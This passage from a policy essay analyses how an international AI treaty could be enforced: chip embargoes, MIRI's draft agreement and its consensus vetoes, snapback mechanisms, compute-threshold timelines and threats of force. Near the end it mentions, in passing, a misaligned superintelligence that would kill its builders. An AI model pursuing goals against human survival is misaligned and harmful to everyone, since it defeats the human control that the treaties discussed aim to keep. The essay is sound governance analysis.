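*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* models its penalty on the NPT's restrictions on nuclear exports to states that have not accepted safeguards. An international AI agency would monitor compliance with agreed safeguards. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to sell large numbers of the most advanced chips to any state not judged compliant, and would reconsider if it came into compliance. This would require only the governments that control the chip supply chain, which the paper lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands,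 Japan and South Korea, and not a referral to the Security Council. But the paper expects China to stay outside the agency, so the scheme would mostly discipline importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) adds that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified, reported on and independently audited. If they are right about the incentives, neither side would gain by cheating, so an AI treaty could work with lighter penalties than the nuclear regime uses. Each side would still have to believe that the other was holding back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore calls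 for a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and "enforceable brakes".

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written out the enforcement clauses in full. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and puts any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement with the help of a technical body. They name a precedent for each article:

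| Clause | What it provides | Main precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints | The accused state acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days | The Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days |
| Challenge inspections | The state opens the site within 24 hours of the Council's call | The same convention, which allows up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive |
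| Penalties | The Council can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force | The same convention's article on penalties |
| Monitoring of chips | Operators switch off chips if inspectors cannot verify their use | IAEA cameras and seals; US slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without an inspector on site |
| Chip sales | Members normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members | Export controls on nuclear and chemical materials |
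| Withdrawal | A departing state gives 12 months' notice and gives up its large clusters | The Outer Space Treaty's one-year notice; UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a precedent shows only that states can agree to something similar, and that a similar measure may not work as well for AI. Some of the clauses they propose go well beyond the precedents. The OPCW can suspend a violator's rights but cannot order it to hand over equipment as a penalty. They also found no earlier treaty that requires as much of a member that withdraws.

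### Findings against China or the United States

The draft departs furthest from the Chemical Weapons Convention in its voting rules. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. Scher and colleagues keep challenge inspections but require their Council to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres.

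The consensus rule covers all "proactive" decisions, which presumably include findings of violation and penalties. Each Council member can also veto decisions by the technical body, such as a decision that inspectors can't verify what certain chips are doing. China or the United States could therefore use its veto to keep suspect chips running on its own territory.

Referral to the Security Council would not solve this, since both leading AI powers have vetoes there too. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps that should normally come before the use of force, but against either of these countries that appeal would be a formality.

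Barring the accused state from voting goes too far in a body with two members. If China cannot vote on a US complaint against it, the United States decides alone and can uphold its own complaint. The problem is easier to solve with more members, and the draft allows the Council to expand. A board like the IAEA's, which decides by simple majority, could make a finding against the United States or China. But neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has ever made one against a permanent member of the Security Council, so it is hard to know whether governments would vote for it.

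Referral to the Security Council is more promising against a third country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, so both would have a strong reason to stop others. When the permanent members agree, the Council can act quickly, as it did when it imposed sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. But they might not agree about a particular country, because the violator might be an ally or an important customer of one of them.

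The draft makes better use of the veto in its rule for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. If the inspectors disagree, the run cannot go ahead, much as disagreement in the Security Council meant that sanctions on Iran returned. An operator with a secret cluster would not ask for approval. But where negotiators have a choice, they should require agreement to permit training rather than to impose penalties.

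### Designing an AI snapback

The snapback on Iran worked legally because the UN Security Council voted on whether to continue a benefit to Iran, the suspension of sanctions. An AI snapback would also need a benefit that states want and that others can stop. Several benefits meet this condition, and they differ mainly in what a violator would keep after others stopped them.

| Benefit | When it stops | What the violator keeps |
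| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases of advanced chips | At the next delivery | Every chip already delivered |
| Rented compute in other countries (cloud access) | Within hours | Its own data centres and any model it has copied home |
| Remote use of another country's model | Within hours | Its own models |
| Chips that need a regularly renewed licence | When the licence expires | Any chips without this feature |
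| Its own clusters on neutral territory | When the host cuts off access | Clusters at home |

The best penalty, if it worked, would be to withhold the approvals that licensed chips need to run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a small extra processor on the chip that must keep receiving signed approvals, or the chip slows down or stops. A state could then lose the use of chips it already owned. But existing chips lack the feature, and Scher and colleagues warn that current technology probably has security holes that would let an owner bypass remote controls. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China letting the other switch off computers that its armed forces rely on.

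Scher and colleagues mention the neutral-territory option only briefly, as a way to discourage withdrawal, but it deserves more attention. If both countries kept some of their large clusters in a country such as Switzerland, each would lose something similar by cheating. Halting chip sales would not affect them equally, because the United States is the main supplier. The host would need to resist pressure from both countries, and neither would put its most sensitive work there.

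Negotiators must also decide who may trigger the penalty. The Iranian clause let a single government do it, which the other parties could tolerate because the penalty could fall only on Iran. In an AI treaty every member could be accused, and one with a strong AI industry might use the clause against a commercial rival. A reasonable compromise would require either three members to sign the notice or one member to submit it with an inspectors' report of an unregistered cluster. The accused member's benefits would then stop after 14 days unless two thirds of the members, excluding the accusers and the accused, voted to continue them.

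The treaty would also have to settle in advance the kinds of disputes that arose over the Iranian clause. In 2020, states disagreed about whether the United States still counted as a participant two years after announcing its withdrawal. An AI treaty could define a member as any state on its official list, remove a state from the list only when a formal withdrawal takes effect, and bar a state from triggering the clause while it openly refuses to meet its own obligations.

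In 2025 Iran and its supporters argued that the Europeans had skipped stages of the nuclear deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves. An AI treaty could prevent the first argument by ending each stage when its time runs out, whether or not anybody has met. The second is harder to deal with fairly. The simplest rule would treat another member's breach as grounds for a separate complaint, never as a defence. That would have been harsh on Iran, which was complying when the United States left, so the treaty should also penalise a state that leaves. A named official could check these formal points within two days, and any appeal would have to wait until the penalty had started.

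Finally, the officials who carry out the penalty need a permanent mandate and a budget that no member can block. The Iranian clause provided for neither, and the restored sanctions ended up without investigators.

This procedure would work fairly well for the hypothetical cluster under a high cap. If three members gave notice on day 60, the accused state would lose its benefits on day 74, which is 71 days before the cluster reached 10²⁶ operations. The state might still decide that the training run was worth losing them, especially if it depended little on others for chips or computing.

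### Chip supply as a penalty

Sanctions relief can be only partly reversed. When UN sanctions returned in 2025, Iran kept whatever it had earned from trade while they were lifted. Restoring AI chip sales as a reward carries a more direct risk, because money has many uses, while chips add to the very capacity the treaty is trying to limit and can be used immediately in a banned training run. If the buyer cheats, the seller can withhold only future deliveries.

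A chip embargo works slowly. Suppose a country buys 100,000 chips a year and each lasts four years, so that it has 400,000 in use. If sales stop, about 4,100 chips, or roughly 1%, wear out in the first 15 days. After a year, the country still has 300,000. It could therefore finish the training run on the cluster of 20,000 chips despite the embargo.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them in years or even months, so a developer that can't get new ones falls behind. This is a good reason to expect that cutting off a country's chip supply would weaken its position over several years, but a cutoff wouldn't help much against a single training run.

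Scher and colleagues deal with the problem partly by requiring the Council's consensus for sales of chipmaking machines between members, while sales of chips normally go through. Their draft restricts the machines more because a state could join the treaty, build up its industry and then leave. The Council could also cap annual chip production to stop states from stockpiling chips. Selling chips in small batches, or renting out computing time instead of selling chips, would also help.

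A chip embargo works as a penalty against China and other importers, though it will get weaker as China's own chip industry grows. It is not a realistic threat against the United States, because the closest American allies would have to take part and American companies could still draw on their own chip designs. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips.

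Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and recommend that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. By contrast, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls off the table and limit US-Chinese talks to a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiating anything like an arms-control deal.

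MacCarthy and Schonander's approach is easier to start, and such talks might eventually lead to something bigger. But it provides no benefit that could be suspended as a penalty. The United States can use chip controls to keep China behind, or it can offer to ease them in exchange for compliance with an AI limit, and the two aims conflict. If Chinese companies would stay cut off even if China complied, the controls would give China no reason to comply. Iraq was in much the same position by 1998, when it had little reason to think that disarming would end the sanctions.

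A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 illustrates this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been using Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. Losing that access would probably slow Chinese developers but not stop them, since China also makes some AI chips. But the rule is not tied to any AI limit, so China cannot get it lifted by accepting one. The rule would become leverage for a treaty if the United States offered to lift it in return for verified limits and could quickly reimpose it.

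Remote access suits that purpose much better than chip sales. A cloud provider still has the chips after it closes a customer's account, so lifting the rule would not permanently add to China's capacity, apart from any models Chinese companies had trained in the meantime.

### How fast a decision has to be

The time the parties have depends mostly on where they set the cap. The table shows how long the hypothetical cluster would take to reach each threshold at its assumed speed and efficiency.

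| Threshold in operations | Where it appears | 20,000 chips | 16 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | The 2023 draft treaty | 2 minutes | 43 hours |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft | 35 hours | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's AI Act | 15 days | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ | California's 2025 law | 145 days | 500 years |

Under MIRI's draft, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint. If the complaint arrived just as training began, the cluster would break the cap an hour before the acknowledgement was due. Scher and colleagues deliberately set aggressive deadlines, far shorter than those in any of the older treaties, but no complaints procedure could move fast enough to stop a cluster from exceeding a cap that low.

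The historical procedures took much longer. The next table assumes, generously, that the cluster starts training on the day each clock starts.

| Procedure | Clock starts | Time | Operations by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's draft, until inspectors get in | Complaint | 6 days, if the Council agrees at once | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Snapback on Iran, last stage | Notice to the Security Council | 30 days | 2 × 10²⁵ |
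| Chemical weapons challenge inspection, final report | Notice to the inspected state | About 39 days | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Snapback on Iran, as designed | First complaint | 65 days | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| First UN sanctions on Iran | Referral in 2006 | 322 days | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| First UN sanctions on Iran | Public suspicion in 2002 | 1,592 days | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Snapback on Iran, as used | First complaint in 2020 | 2,083 days | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

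A cluster of 20,000 older chips needs 15 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, and none of the earlier procedures would have finished in that time. The last stage of the snapback alone would have taken 30 days. With a cap of 10²⁶, the cluster would need 150 days, so the procedures with fixed timetables would finish in time, but those that wait for governments to agree would not. A cluster ten times the size would reach 10²⁶ operations in 15 days, which is too soon even for the fixed timetables.

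Faster votes would only partly solve this problem. A registration rule would help more, because a state has to buy 20,000 chips, build or convert a facility and connect the power before it can train anything, which probably gives the other parties months to act. MIRI's limit of 16 chips follows the same logic, since a cluster that small would need five years to reach the draft's cap. Because an operator could still link many small clusters, the draft also bans research into training methods that would make this easier.

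Cutting off access to compute can still be a useful penalty after a model has been trained, because its owner needs chips to run it and to train the next one. The penalty would be weaker than one might hope, since running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it.

### Whether penalties can be automatic

Findlay concluded from the IAEA's record that non-compliance procedures cannot be automatic, although letting penalties start without a decision would save time. The agency's Statute made the procedures automatic on paper, but honest mistakes and serious cheating often look alike at first, and officials and governments kept using their discretion.

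The snapback is the best evidence against this view, but only partial evidence, because its drafters removed discretion from just one stage, the imposing of the penalty. The penalty was automatic once a government had complained, but the decision to complain stayed political, and the Europeans put off the final step for more than five years. After the sanctions returned, Russia and China refused to help carry them out.

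Limits on chips are easier to automate than nuclear rules, since two inspectors who count the chips in a building should get the same answer. This advantage is much smaller for limits on operations. Scholefield and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should cover only a model's initial training or also its later refinement and use. Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models, so a developer who worked in stages could argue for weeks over which limit applied.

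MIRI's draft also lets the head of the technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council extends it. A training run that is legal one day could therefore be a violation the next. The draft would need a grace period for any automatic penalty to be fair.

Automatic penalties therefore fit a registration rule better than a training cap. They also make more sense when an innocent state can recover quickly. Delaying a chip shipment by two weeks does little harm if the accusation is wrong. Switching off a large data centre could interrupt services that millions of people use, and an alarm from a power meter is far too little evidence to justify that. Findlay's objection is persuasive for formal findings and heavy penalties, but negotiators could probably agree on a short automatic pause in chip deliveries and cloud access when a state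 fails to explain an unregistered cluster in time.

The draft's rule on unverifiable chips is also automatic, but it would apply whenever inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, even without proof that anybody had cheated. The IAEA's Board can similarly report a state when inspectors can't rule out that nuclear material has been diverted. Iraq's experience shows the danger of this approach when the accused has destroyed the evidence and cannot prove its innocence. An AI company is in a better position than Iraq was, because it can always satisfy the inspectors by turning the chips off.

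### Threats to use force

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows force under a clause called "Protective Actions". If a member has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, it may respond with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, announce what it is attacking and why, and stop when the threat is over. Other members agree in advance not to retaliate. The clause also applies to states that have left the treaty and to states that never joined.

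Under this part of the draft, any member can decide for itself, without a Council vote, that the evidence is good enough to act on. The Council reviews the action afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own attack had been unjustified. The draft forbids using such an action as a pretext for regime change, but under the consensus rule nobody could enforce that ban against either country.

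In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as strikes on data centres. They thought large AI projects were easy enough to sabotage that this deterrence already existed among the great powers, and that governments should make it more stable.

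The threat is attractive because it needs no finding, referral or vote, so it could in principle work within 15 days. It also gives a government a reason to accept inspections, since inspectors could reassure rivals who might otherwise attack. Scher and colleagues add that states may resort to force anyway, and that written rules would make it clearer when they will.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, however. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. A government enforcing an AI limit would have to attack first, based on intelligence about a training run that may look the same from outside as a lawful one. It might attack by mistake, or learn of a violation only after the operator had copied the model elsewhere.

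Escalation is also a serious risk. A cyberattack on a data centre in China or the United States might not start a war, but a missile strike could, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Because each knows the other faces this risk, a threat to launch such a strike is hard to believe. The threat is more believable against countries that cannot hit back, but those are not the leading AI developers.

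The draft's legal basis for using force is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, but most lawyers think this requires at least an imminent attack, and training a model is hard to describe as one. Members can promise not to retaliate, but they cannot waive the rights of a state outside the treaty, and obligations under the UN Charter take priority over those in other treaties. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for force include Operation Desert Fox in 1998 and the 2025 strikes on Iran. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years after Desert Fox, and by November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in Iran.

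*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, points to a difference from nuclear weapons that might make force less necessary. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human survival, would kill its builders along with everybody else. A government that believed this would not need threats to stop it. Threats are meant for governments that don't believe it, and these governments would probably see an attack on their data centres as an attempt to keep them behind. Like Iraq after the 1981 raid on its reactor, they might rebuild in secret.
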